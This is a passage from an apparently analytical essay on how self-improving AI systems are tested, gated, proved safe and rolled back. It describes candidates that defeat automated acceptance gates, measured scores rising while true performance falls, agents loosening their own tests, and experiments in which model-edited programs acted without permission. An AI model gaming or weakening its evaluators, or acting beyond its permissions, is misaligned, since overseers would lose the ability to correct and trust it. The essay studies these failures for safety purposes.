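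These guarantees also become unreliable when the tasks change. Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better of two versions could later become the worse one. Their error-controlling gate produced an average sensitivity and specificity of about 69 per cent over the whole period, compared with 71 per cent for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A self-improving AI is likely to break that condition as its work changes from version to version.

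### How long can a gate keep accepting improvements?

A gate with a fixed lifetime error budget δ and a limit on the evidence per attempt can adopt only finitely many changes, even if every candidate is a real improvement. Wu and colleagues prove this for tests in which no result can be more than C times as likely from a good candidate as from a worthless one. The gate passes a worthless candidate at attempt k with probability at most α_k, so it passes a good one with probability at most C × α_k. The α_k sum to at most δ over all attempts, so the expected number of adoptions is at most C × δ, and adoptions eventually stop.

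They might not stop for a very long time. In a test with 512 yes-or-no observations, C can be as large as 2^512, or about 10^154. Wu and colleagues say that their result cannot be used to predict when a real system would stall.

If every test has 100,000 pairs, the sample-size formula guarantees an 80 per cent chance of adopting a 2-point gain up to about the 37th attempt. With 200,000 pairs, it does so until almost the 80,000th. This limit therefore matters little to a developer who can slowly increase the size of the tests. The developer can also continue by starting a new budget, but then the original lifetime guarantee no longer holds.

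Feng and colleagues had already run into this problem, which statisticians call alpha-death. Their gate avoids it by limiting errors within a moving window, set at 15 time points in the simulations. Once a test leaves the window, its share of the error budget can be used again. The guarantee covers any one window but not the whole sequence, so errors can still accumulate from window to window. Feng and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic gate cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

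Shrinking gains are probably a more serious limit. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a gate that accepts a candidate only if it does sufficiently better on tasks that the incumbent fails and its performance changes very little on tasks that the incumbent already completes. To be safe, the gate counts all of the permitted change as a possible loss.

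That caution creates a performance ceiling. An agent that succeeds at nearly everything has few failures left to fix, so even a perfect candidate cannot gain enough to outweigh the possible loss. Suppose agents either pass or fail each task, and the gate permits an average change of 5 per cent on the tasks the incumbent completes. With perfect measurement, no candidate can pass the gate once the incumbent's success rate reaches about 95 per cent. With a total measurement error of three percentage points, the ceiling falls to about 92 per cent.

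Cai and colleagues show that a different rule can pass this ceiling by measuring how much each candidate loses on the tasks that the incumbent completes. The ceiling therefore comes from the earlier rule and is not a limit on self-improvement itself. But smaller gains are still harder to confirm under any rule. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the minimum number of candidate runs doubles each time the remaining distance to a perfect score halves.

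An experiment with data-science programming tasks shows that an acceptance test can stop accepting modifications long before a system runs out of improvements. Agents produced 288 modifications, but only two passed a validation test with 48 tasks. When Cai and colleagues evaluated the modifications on other tasks, about a third appeared to meet the target gain of 5 points, although that estimate is rough. The acceptance test had rejected one candidate because the lower limit on its gain was 3.8 points. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points.

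### Average scores and rare disasters

None of these gates limits the probability of a critical failure. Wu and colleagues state that their theorem does not bound catastrophic losses, and Cai and colleagues prove guarantees only for expected reward and average changes in performance. A process can therefore stay within a 5 per cent budget for false acceptances and still exceed its risk budget for critical failures.

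Suppose a candidate completes 2 per cent more tasks than the incumbent but deletes a user's files once in 100,000 runs. In a test with 51,000 pairs, it has a 40 per cent chance of deleting anything, and one deletion would lower the measured gain by only 0.002 percentage points. The gate will very probably adopt the candidate, which is the correct decision judged by average score. By the rule of three, ruling out such a failure rate would take about 300,000 runs without a deletion.

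The developer could instead give disasters more weight in the score, for example by counting each deletion as 1,000 failed tasks. The deletions would then lower the candidate's average score by about one point, but it would still count as an improvement of about one point. The test would also need far more pairs. In the sample-size formula, the number of pairs grows with the square of the range of possible scores, so a range 1,000 times as wide requires about a million times as many. A test designed for rare, large losses would need fewer, but it would still have to run long enough to encounter them.

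A modification can also raise the average score and end the improvement process. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which an agent adopts a real improvement and can then no longer generate any modification that meets the target. By the usual standard, the gate's decision to accept that improvement still counts as correct.

To prevent this, a developer could also test a candidate's ability to make further improvements. Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine does this in a basic way by checking that each new agent can still edit code. Measuring how *well* a candidate improves itself would require running it through several cycles, so each observation would take as much compute as a short self-improvement run.

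## Can a proof or an automated checker remove the risk?

Test runs can show only that a failure is rare, and the rarer it must be, the more runs are needed. A proof covers every possible run. If developers could prove before adopting each candidate that it cannot fail critically, p would be close to zero and testing would no longer limit the speed of self-improvement.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that relies on proofs alone. A Gödel machine starts with two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, generates new code that could replace some or all of the machine's software, including the searcher itself, and looks for a proof that the replacement would be worthwhile. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers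 know about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for the computation used.

The machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now has a higher expected utility than keeping the present code. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the comparison includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative. The machine's proof must also account for all later rewrites the change would lead to, so the machine would not accept a quick gain that ruined its ability to improve, unless further improvement had no value. For example, it might well delete its proof searcher in a task where the best strategy is to repeat one action forever.

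The machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements have no proof, because any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, it gets one part in 10^20 of the time. Even if that program runs in a millisecond, the searcher would take about three billion years to find it. Some proofs are much easier to find, such as Schmidhuber's example of a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the negligible time needed to install the change.

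Developers of learned systems also usually have nothing precise to prove. The Gödel machine can compare two versions because its axioms define utility, but no one has axioms that define a helpful answer to a user's question. Even with such a definition, proving that retraining had not made a model worse would require reasoning about how billions of weights act together on every possible input. Practical systems named after the Gödel machine, such as Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on test results instead of proofs.

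### The Löbian obstacle

Even an agent built entirely from logic has difficulty approving its successors. MIRI's *New report* (2015) points out that an agent that could predict a successor's actions in detail would already be as intelligent as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about those actions in general terms.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same proof system. The difficulty arises in four steps:

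1. Before creating the successor, the agent must prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It cannot check the actions one by one, since it does not know what they will be. It knows only that the successor will have proved each one safe.
3. It must therefore prove that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. The successor uses the same proof system, so the agent must prove that its own proofs about safety are always right.

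Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents an agent from vouching for all its successor's proofs. Any proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof that action X is safe, then X is safe" only if it can already prove that X is safe. An agent that could vouch for all its successor's proofs would therefore be able to prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same difficulty for a machine that rewrites its own code. The machine should make sure that it will still reason correctly after the change, but it cannot establish that even its current reasoning is sound.

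This could affect a Gödel machine that is considering a rewrite of its proof searcher, because the new searcher's value depends on whether the theorems it proves are true. Schmidhuber is right that a proof of the rewrite's value would also cover all later rewrites, but the machine might never find that proof.

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system, which the agent's own system can prove reliable. But that successor must give its own successor a still weaker one, so reasoning power declines with every cycle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on tiling agents contains two constructions that avoid a complete decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. But *Embedded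 Agency* (2019) notes that such results so far cover only limited ways of making decisions, such as looking for an acceptable option instead of the best one.

Developers could also forbid the machine to rewrite certain parts of its code, but then it could not improve those parts. Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and presents two logics that remain consistent. To avoid Löb's theorem, a logic has to give up or weaken at least one of the theorem's assumptions. One of these is that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it.

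An agent could also settle for probable safety instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch some first results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and accepts that the system will not be globally optimal.

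Approximate trust can bring back the compounding problem, because small independent doubts about each successor add up over many cycles.

The obstacle matters less when people do the checking. It arises because the agent must prove that its own proof system is reliable, whereas a developer can assume that a well-established system is reliable and use it to check every version. MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. It studied agents that do so as the best available model of how an agent might reason about a more intelligent successor.

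### A candidate that defeats any gate

An automated acceptance gate can use a test suite, a model that scores candidates, or a program that reviews code instead of proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automated gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else if it must decide on every possible candidate.

Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The gate is a program that reads the code of the incumbent and the candidate, always finishes, and then accepts or rejects the candidate. Suppose a perfect gate exists and the incumbent outputs 0, which gives it a score of 0. Someone could then write a candidate that does the following:

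1. Run the gate on the incumbent's code and on this candidate's own code.
2. If the gate accepts this candidate, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects this candidate, output 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own complete code in this way. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0, which is no better than the incumbent, so the gate has made a false acceptance. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. The gate is wrong either way, so a perfect gate cannot exist.

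The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a result Henry Rice published in 1953, which implies that no program can correctly decide such questions about all programs.

A gate can't be guaranteed to succeed even at an easier task than the one Rice's theorem covers. In this task, the gate has to find just one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any, and it may read the code of the program that generates the list. The generator can fill the list with copies of the incumbent and one special candidate, which outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 if not. The gate then either selects a program that is no improvement or selects nothing although an improvement was available.

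Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. If a gate had at most a one-in-three chance of error on every candidate, another program could try all the gate's possible random choices and take the majority decision. That program would be a perfect gate, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. An agent that sees which of its proposals succeed may also learn to predict the gate's decisions without seeing the code.

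We can infer little from these theorems about how often a gate will fail in practice. An ordinary candidate does not run the gate and then do the opposite, and the theorems give no value for detection coverage, c, on the candidates a real system produces. They become more relevant as agents get better at predicting their evaluators. The behaviour of a model that is careful only when it recognises a test also depends on the checking, though in a less extreme way.

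A developer whose main concern is safety also doesn't need a perfect gate. A gate that rejects everything makes no false acceptances, so the theorem rules out only the combination of no false acceptances and no missed improvements. It therefore limits progress more than safety. A more useful gate could accept a candidate only if it comes with a valid proof that it is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Under their score, a program that never stops scores 0, so proving that a candidate is better than such an incumbent requires a proof that the incumbent will run forever. No sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

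The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always finishes. This does not show that people would judge candidates better.

### How a measured score can rise while the true score falls

The guarantees return if the gate considers a limited number of candidates and runs each for a limited time. A candidate now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate can run the candidates one after another, stop each after T steps, and select the first that scores higher than the incumbent. It will never select a candidate that is not better by this score, and it will find an improvement if there is one among the candidates it considers. (It also needs a time limit on generating each proposal.)

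The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem. To compute the gate's decision, it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. The gate allows each candidate T steps, so running the gate takes more than T steps. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

Most real systems already limit testing in this way, so the impossibility theorems do not describe their situation. The cost is that the guarantee now covers only what the gate measures. Moser and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a sequence of modifications that a gate with a time limit would accept every time, although each one makes the system worse. With ten tasks, the sequence looks like this:

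| Version | Tasks solved in time (measured score) | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks failed | All tasks solved (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each modification speeds up one slow task and breaks another slow task. Breaking a slow task doesn't lower the measured score, because the gate already counted its slow solution as a failure. After five modifications, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This decline requires no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the gate.

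The gates that control false acceptances statistically would not prevent this, because every gain in the measured score is real. Comparing each candidate with all earlier versions prevented bio-creep in the simulations of medical software, but it would not work here either, because each version in the table beats all its predecessors on the measured score.

If a slow answer is useless to users, the measured score is the right one and the system has improved. If they would have waited, the developer can detect the loss by occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit. In this example, doing so after every second modification would reveal the problem before the system had lost more than two tasks. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the two scores could diverge if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

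Raising the tests' time limit reveals only the losses that appear in longer runs. If the tests leave out a whole kind of task, a system can trade away its ability at that task in the same way, and running the same tests for longer will not reveal the loss.

### Limiting what the system can become

A self-modifying system can also become too flexible for the amount of data it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. The learner can modify itself by raising the degree of the polynomial, which lets it fit more complicated patterns. If it keeps doing so whenever the fit improves, it can eventually fit any set of labels on its training points, even random ones. For 100 different points, a polynomial of degree 99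 is enough. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the learner will classify new points correctly.

Statisticians measure this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. If a family's VC dimension is finite, learning theory guarantees that, given enough examples, the model that best fits them will probably perform almost as well as the best model in the family, whatever the distribution of the data.

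Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps such a guarantee if and only if the family of all models it could reach by modifying itself has finite VC dimension. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because many families of limited capacity can together form one with unlimited capacity.

A proposed gate sets two conditions for adopting a change. The candidate model must belong to a family that the developer chose in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. It must also beat the current model on validation data by a margin of τ plus 2ε, where ε is the largest likely error in measuring any model in the family. With high probability, every adopted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. This holds however many candidates the system tries, even if it reuses the same validation data each time. The minimum improvement τ also limits the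 number of adoptions. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best model in the family has an error rate of 10 per cent, and τ is one percentage point, the system can adopt at most 20 changes.

The measurement error ε is roughly √(K/n) for n validation examples, ignoring constant factors. With K at 1,000 and a million examples, ε is about three percentage points, so a candidate needs a measured gain of more than six points. A neural network with a billion weights typically has a VC dimension of a billion or more, and reducing ε to one point would take about ten trillion examples.

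The guarantee therefore does not cover large models or systems whose capacity grows without limit, but they may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does far better than such worst-case bounds predict. Like the statistical gates, their theorems assume that all the data come from one unchanging distribution.

The two conditions offer no protection if the system can rewrite them. Wang and colleagues say that the developer must fix the gate in place or have something else guard it, and that this guard would need protection too. They do not claim to have solved this problem, which is much the same as the one de Garis raised.

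### What a proof leaves exposed

Proofs are more practical for ordinary code with a precise requirement. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a small programming system in which a running program can change the rules of its own language. Every change must come with a proof that the new language is a conservative extension of the original, meaning roughly that existing programs still give the same results. A program called Lean checks each proof.

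One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplication command, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. A program can change the gate's requirements, but only through another gate one level up. Amin suggests that language models could write both the modifications and the proofs, which would avoid the slow, blind search of Schmidhuber's original design. Nobody would have to trust the language model, because an invalid proof would fail the check.

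A valid proof shows only that the code meets the stated requirement. Amin's requirement rules out regressions in existing programs, but it would not by itself exclude a new command that deletes a user's backups, because no existing program uses that command. Whoever writes the requirement would have to foresee that danger, just as testers have to think of the right tests.

The proof may also rest on a false assumption. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent can prove things about its environment only by assuming how probable different environments are and how reliable its memory is. Since these assumptions are arbitrary, the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Theorems of pure mathematics do not have this weakness, but most questions about safety concern the outside world.

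Proofs still have the advantage Yudkowsky claimed for them, which is that an assumption shared by every cycle adds its risk only once. They lose this advantage if each cycle needs a new assumption, for example because each successor gets new tools.

Hardware faults remain a risk even if the requirement and the assumptions are right. Schmidhuber notes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine's theorems would be true only with some probability. Checking a proof usually takes little time, so a developer can repeat the check on several computers. But the adopted program runs on imperfect hardware for as long as it is in use. Developers can reduce this risk by proving that the program still works if any single instruction goes wrong, so a failure would require at least two faults.

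For an agent that edits its harness, a proof may be most useful for protecting a barrier around the most dangerous actions. A developer might prove that the code controlling file permissions never lets the agent delete backups, and that no edit to a prompt or an ordinary tool can change that code. The developer could then count only the dangerous edits towards N, because the proof would show that the others cannot weaken the barrier. A similar barrier around a retrained model or a new successor would limit what the model can do to the protected systems, but the model could still give harmful advice or write faulty code for its successor.

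## Do backups and rollback make failures harmless?

Developers do not have to prevent bad modifications if they can stop them from doing damage. They can run each candidate as a separate copy, test it there and delete it if it fails, while the current version keeps running. If they catch a failure this way, they lose only time and computing power. The Darwin Gödel Machine could continue after producing many broken candidates because it kept their parents in an archive.

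Suppose 5 per cent of candidates contain a fault that would cause a critical failure after adoption. If developers adopted every candidate, the risk of at least one critical failure over a hundred cycles would exceed 99 per cent. If their tests caught 99 per cent of the harmful candidates, the formula p = h(1 − c) gives a risk of 0.05 per cent per cycle, and the total risk would fall to 4.9 per cent.

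| Detection coverage (c) | 100 cycles | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

*Total risk of a critical failure when 5 per cent of candidates are harmful.*

A system can fail often and still improve quickly, provided its tests catch the failures. If the tests reject one candidate in twenty, the system needs about 5 per cent more candidates to adopt the same number of changes. If they reject half, it needs twice as many.

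Rollback lets developers undo faults that get past the tests. If they can undo nine in ten of these faults in time to prevent lasting harm, the total risk over a hundred cycles falls from 4.9 to about 0.5 per cent.

But c is an average over different kinds of fault. Tests catch almost every crash, but they may never catch a fault that appears only in a situation they don't cover. If one harmful candidate in a hundred has a fault of that kind, c cannot rise above 99 per cent, however often developers repeat the tests. The mix of faults can also change. Suppose a system becomes a better programmer, and the share of its candidates that are harmful falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If the remaining faults are subtler, so that the tests catch 95 per cent of them instead of 99 per cent, p is still 0.05 per cent.

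A staged release, like the one proposed for self-driving cars, limits the damage from faults that the tests miss, because the old version stays ready to take over. If a new version gets 10,000 runs before a wider release of a million, a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs will do damage about ten times in the first stage. Without that stage, it could do damage about a thousand times. But a fault that occurs once in a million runs has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the first stage, so the stage offers little protection if a single occurrence would be catastrophic.

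### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A machine can be more reliable than its parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build such a machine from components that each give a wrong output with a fixed probability ε.

His basic idea was to send the same information to three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each machine is wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. With η at 10 per cent, that is 2.8 per cent. The component that counts the votes can also fail, so the full probability of a wrong answer is

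ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 1 per cent, this comes to 3.7 per cent. If the machine votes again at each later stage, the error rate settles at just over 1 per cent instead of growing with the number of stages. This works only if ε is below one in six. Above that, the output gradually becomes no better than a coin toss.

Without independence, the only safe upper limit is ε + 3η, which is larger than η, so errors could build up from stage to stage.

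Voting in threes soon becomes impractical, because the number of components roughly triples with every step of the calculation. For 160 steps, it exceeds the estimated number of electrons in the universe. Von Neumann's second method carries each signal on a bundle of parallel lines and regularly brings stray lines back into agreement with the majority. With components that fail in 0.5 per cent of operations, his formula gives a malfunction rate of about 3 per cent for bundles of 1,000 lines and about three in ten billion for bundles of 10,000.

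Redundancy, then, can largely keep random faults from compounding, but it does much less against bad self-modifications. Von Neumann's components follow a correct design and sometimes fail by chance. A bad modification changes the design, so three copies of the same faulty candidate will give the same wrong answer.

Redundancy may be more useful among the reviewers of a candidate. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful candidates, and any one of them can veto adoption. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only one harmful candidate in a thousand. But if half of the harmful candidates that each reviewer misses are ones that no reviewer can detect, the three together still miss just over 5 per cent. Copies of one language model probably miss many of the same candidates, since even the separately written programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment often failed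 together.

Von Neumann called a constant error rate unrealistic, since a component's reliability can depend on its inputs and its history. He also warned of a case in which "the machine remembers its mistakes". His example was a simple memory circuit that fires at every second moment. If it fails to fire once when it should, it fires at the wrong moments until another mistake happens to correct it.

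Gács (1986) notes that information stored in a machine with unreliable parts decays, so the machine must actively maintain it. Similarly, the test results that developers recorded for archived software can go out of date, even though the files hardly change.

### When the system ignores a good backup

An outdated test result can keep a failed version running while a correct one sits in the archive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Darwin Gödel Machine group) demonstrated this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* with small programs that need permission to act. The tasks included reading protected data during a session, writing a file, using a tool and acting on a user's consent.

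Language models edited these programs over many cycles, usually to make them cheaper to run. The models themselves did not change. A separate record of each program's actions showed whether it had done anything without permission and whether it had completed its permitted work, so a program could not pass by refusing everything.

The original program checked for permission before every action. Some later versions saved money by storing the answer and checking again only when the permission's version number changed. These versions passed all the initial tests. The researchers then added a rule that let one permission depend on another further up a chain. Cancelling the upper permission also cancelled the lower one, but did not change the lower one's version number. A program that relied on that number would keep acting without permission, while the original program still worked correctly.

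In the main experiment, two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced 48 histories of modifications. The archives and selection rules came from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs. The new rule took effect after eight cycles. When the system used the scores stored in the archive to choose which version to run, 22 of the 48 histories still had an unsafe program after 100 cycles, even though all 22 archives also contained a correct one.

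In one history, the system chose a program from the third cycle because the program's stored score was high, even though it scored zero on the new tests. The archive had held correct programs since the ninth cycle.

The remedy was to retest the archived versions under the new rule and replace their old scores. The researchers continued the same histories to the 60th cycle with and without this step. They also tested the final programs on combinations of events that had not been used in selection.

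| Scores used (48 histories each) | Unsafe, current tests | Fully correct, current tests | Unsafe, new combinations | Fully correct, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

Refreshing the scores removed every failure that the current tests could detect, but three of the 48 programs were still unsafe in situations those tests didn't cover. One of the three stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking one request updated that number, which made an old decision about another request look up to date.

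The figure of 22 in 48 is not a general failure rate. All 22 unsafe programs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, while on another task, which used a real program for enforcing permissions, Sonnet's versions were the ones that stayed unsafe. But any system that ranks old versions by old scores can make this mistake when its conditions change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found no step for refreshing scores after tests change, either in the Darwin Gödel Machine functions they used or in the selection code of SICA, another self-improving coding agent.

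Their results also count against the common practice of restoring the last version that passed its tests. In a separate set of 72 histories, they took the latest version from each that had passed the full tests before the rule changed. Under the new rule, 20 of these versions were unsafe, 15 made other errors and 37 were fully correct. Developers therefore need to retest a backup under current conditions before restoring it.

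Retesting has to cover the version that will run. When the system retested only the version it was about to edit, 22 of the 72 histories still ended with an unsafe program in use. When it retested the version it was about to run, none did, at least on the current tests.

### When the gate rejects everything

An acceptance gate normally keeps the current version when it rejects a candidate. That is safe only if the current version still works. If it has also failed, the system can detect the failure and still go on running the failed version.

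Zhang, Wang and colleagues isolated this effect with 42 programs that had already become unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet each proposed two repairs for every program. In 14 cases, six with GPT and eight with Sonnet, the gate rejected both repairs and the current program. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while restoring the original program made all 14 safe. The proposals and test results were the same under both rules.

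The same thing happened in longer runs. Across 198 histories, an unsafe program ran in 346 cycles even though the full set of tests was in use. Each time, the gate had rejected the incumbent and both candidates, but the system ran the incumbent anyway. All but one of these cycles came from a single model, Qwen3 Coder.

Some models also did better when they edited the original version instead of the failed one. Three models left 14 of the 42 programs unsafe when they kept editing the failed version for six cycles, but only one when they edited the original. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly all the programs either way, so this choice may matter less with better models. Even with these two, unsafe or incorrect versions sometimes ran before the repair was ready, and restoring the original prevented that.

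Sometimes there is no good version to restore. In 24 histories, the researchers introduced a requirement that every archived version failed, including the original. The system produced a working repair in the next cycle in 23 of them and took two cycles in the other. In that history, a rule that kept the incumbent left an unsafe program running for one more cycle, while a rule that paused left nothing running. A pause may be a small inconvenience for an agent that books travel, but it could be a serious failure for a system that controls a power grid.

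Rollback did not prevent useful improvement in these experiments. The largest one began with 288 correct programs and ran for 12 cycles. With tested rollback, all 288 final programs were fully correct and needed 43.5 per cent less computation on average than the originals. When the models edited for efficiency without rollback, and with lighter tests in the first three cycles, the average reduction was 60.9 per cent, but only 193 final programs were fully correct. Some of the extra reduction came from skipping necessary checks.

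These savings do not account for the resources used in testing. When each version handled only one batch of work before being replaced, testing used more resources than the improvements saved. With 100 batches per version, the total used with tested rollback was about 65 per cent of what the original program would have used. A version that is replaced quickly has less time to make up for the resources used to test it.

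The setup was favourable because every history started from a correct program and the researchers assumed that the tests were right about whatever they covered. A laboratory that trains a successor has no original version known to be correct under all conditions, and its tests may be wrong.

### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

A developer might check every modification separately, find each one safe, and still end up with an unsafe system. Suppose an agent has a rule that members of an authorised group may use any bank account the agent knows about. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores the details of a bank account in the agent's memory. Neither update does harm alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

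In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases among updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. Established self-improvement methods had produced the updates, with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the same task with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three runs, each update alone still let it do its task, and the two together caused a violation. They then repeated the search with groups of three, which counted only if every smaller combination was safe.

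| Benchmark | Failures from two updates | Failures from three updates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | not tested (too few cases) |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

These percentages do not measure how common such failures are in deployed agents, and the researchers do not claim they do. The banking cases all used variants of one refund request and drew on the same 11 updates, so they are far from independent. But 18 failures came from combinations of three updates, so even testing every pair would not be enough.

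An ordinary acceptance gate tests the whole candidate, so it tests each new update together with all the earlier ones. It can still miss an interaction between two updates if no test uses both. On the banking tasks, a method that retested the whole harness left six of the 22 failures. Checking every action before it took effect left one, but added about 104 seconds to each task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose recording which updates might interact and checking an action only when all the parts of a suspect combination are in use. Their method left two failures, checked about a third of the actions and added about 32 seconds per task.

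The number of combinations grows quickly. If an agent has accumulated n items in each of three components, there are 3n² + n³ ways to combine items from two or three different components. Ten items in each give 1,300 combinations, and a hundred give 1.03 million. At that point, each new item adds 10,200 more. Checking every combination would take far more work per cycle late in the process than at the start.

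These failures are also harder to fix by rollback. Suppose the second update in a harmful pair arrives in cycle 50, and no task uses both updates until cycle 300. Returning to cycle 299 does not help, because that version contains both. The developer has to work out which updates caused the harm together, remove one, and retest everything that depends on it.

### What rollback cannot undo

The same problem arises with any silent failure that later versions inherit. If an archive keeps only the last 50 versions and a fault goes unnoticed for 200 cycles, every backup contains it. Developers of small programs can easily avoid this by keeping versions that are roughly one, two, four, eight and so on cycles old, since about 20 copies reach back half a million cycles. The fault's lasting effects are harder to undo. While the fault was present, the agent may have written notes to its memory or produced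 training data for its successor, and restoring the old code does not remove these.

Developers also have to know that something is wrong before they can decide to roll a system back. Computers routinely recover from crashes, but recovering from a wrong computation is harder, as *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic*, a LessWrong post, points out. If a system's measured score rises while its true score falls, its developers see no reason to roll it back.

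Damage to the evaluator weakens both protections in the model. If a coding agent loosens its own tests, coverage falls for every later candidate, and retesting the archive no longer identifies the good versions, because bad ones pass too. Developers can guard against this by storing the tests where the agent cannot edit them, but they still have to update the tests when conditions change, and each update can introduce an error. The rollback program needs the same protection, since a faulty edit could break it, as edits broke Gödel Agent's improvement function.

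Backups also share faults with the versions they replace. They may run on the same language model, use the same software library or rest on the same mistaken assumption about users. Adding more backups of the same system does not help if its first version already had the fault. An independently built system might not have the fault, but it costs much more than a backup, and developers must keep it capable enough to take over.

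Finally, restoring a program does not reverse what it has already done. In one set of experiments, all 66 of Sonnet's histories ended with a correct program, but 39 of them had run an unsafe one along the way, which a check of the final versions would have missed. The unauthorised actions in these tests were simulated. In real use, an agent might have published private data, paid the wrong person or deleted the only copy of a file, and restoring its code would not have undone any of this.

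A barrier outside the program can prevent some of this harm. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a separate guard check permission at the moment of each action, none of the 288 final programs did anything unauthorised, although 35 failed to do some permitted work. The guard worked because the rules defined exactly what was permitted, but no such definition exists for harmful advice or a misleading research result.

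Developers can also delay actions that are hard to reverse. Holding an agent's payments for a day, for example, gives people time to cancel the wrong ones. But an agent that adopts a new version every hour will have replaced itself 24 times before anyone has to decide whether the first version's payments were right.

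## How far does testing limit the speed of an intelligence explosion?

Testing makes each cycle longer. How much this slows self-improvement depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes, how often a cycle succeeds and how much each success gains. A simple formula puts these together:

growth rate = s × ln(G) / (D + T)

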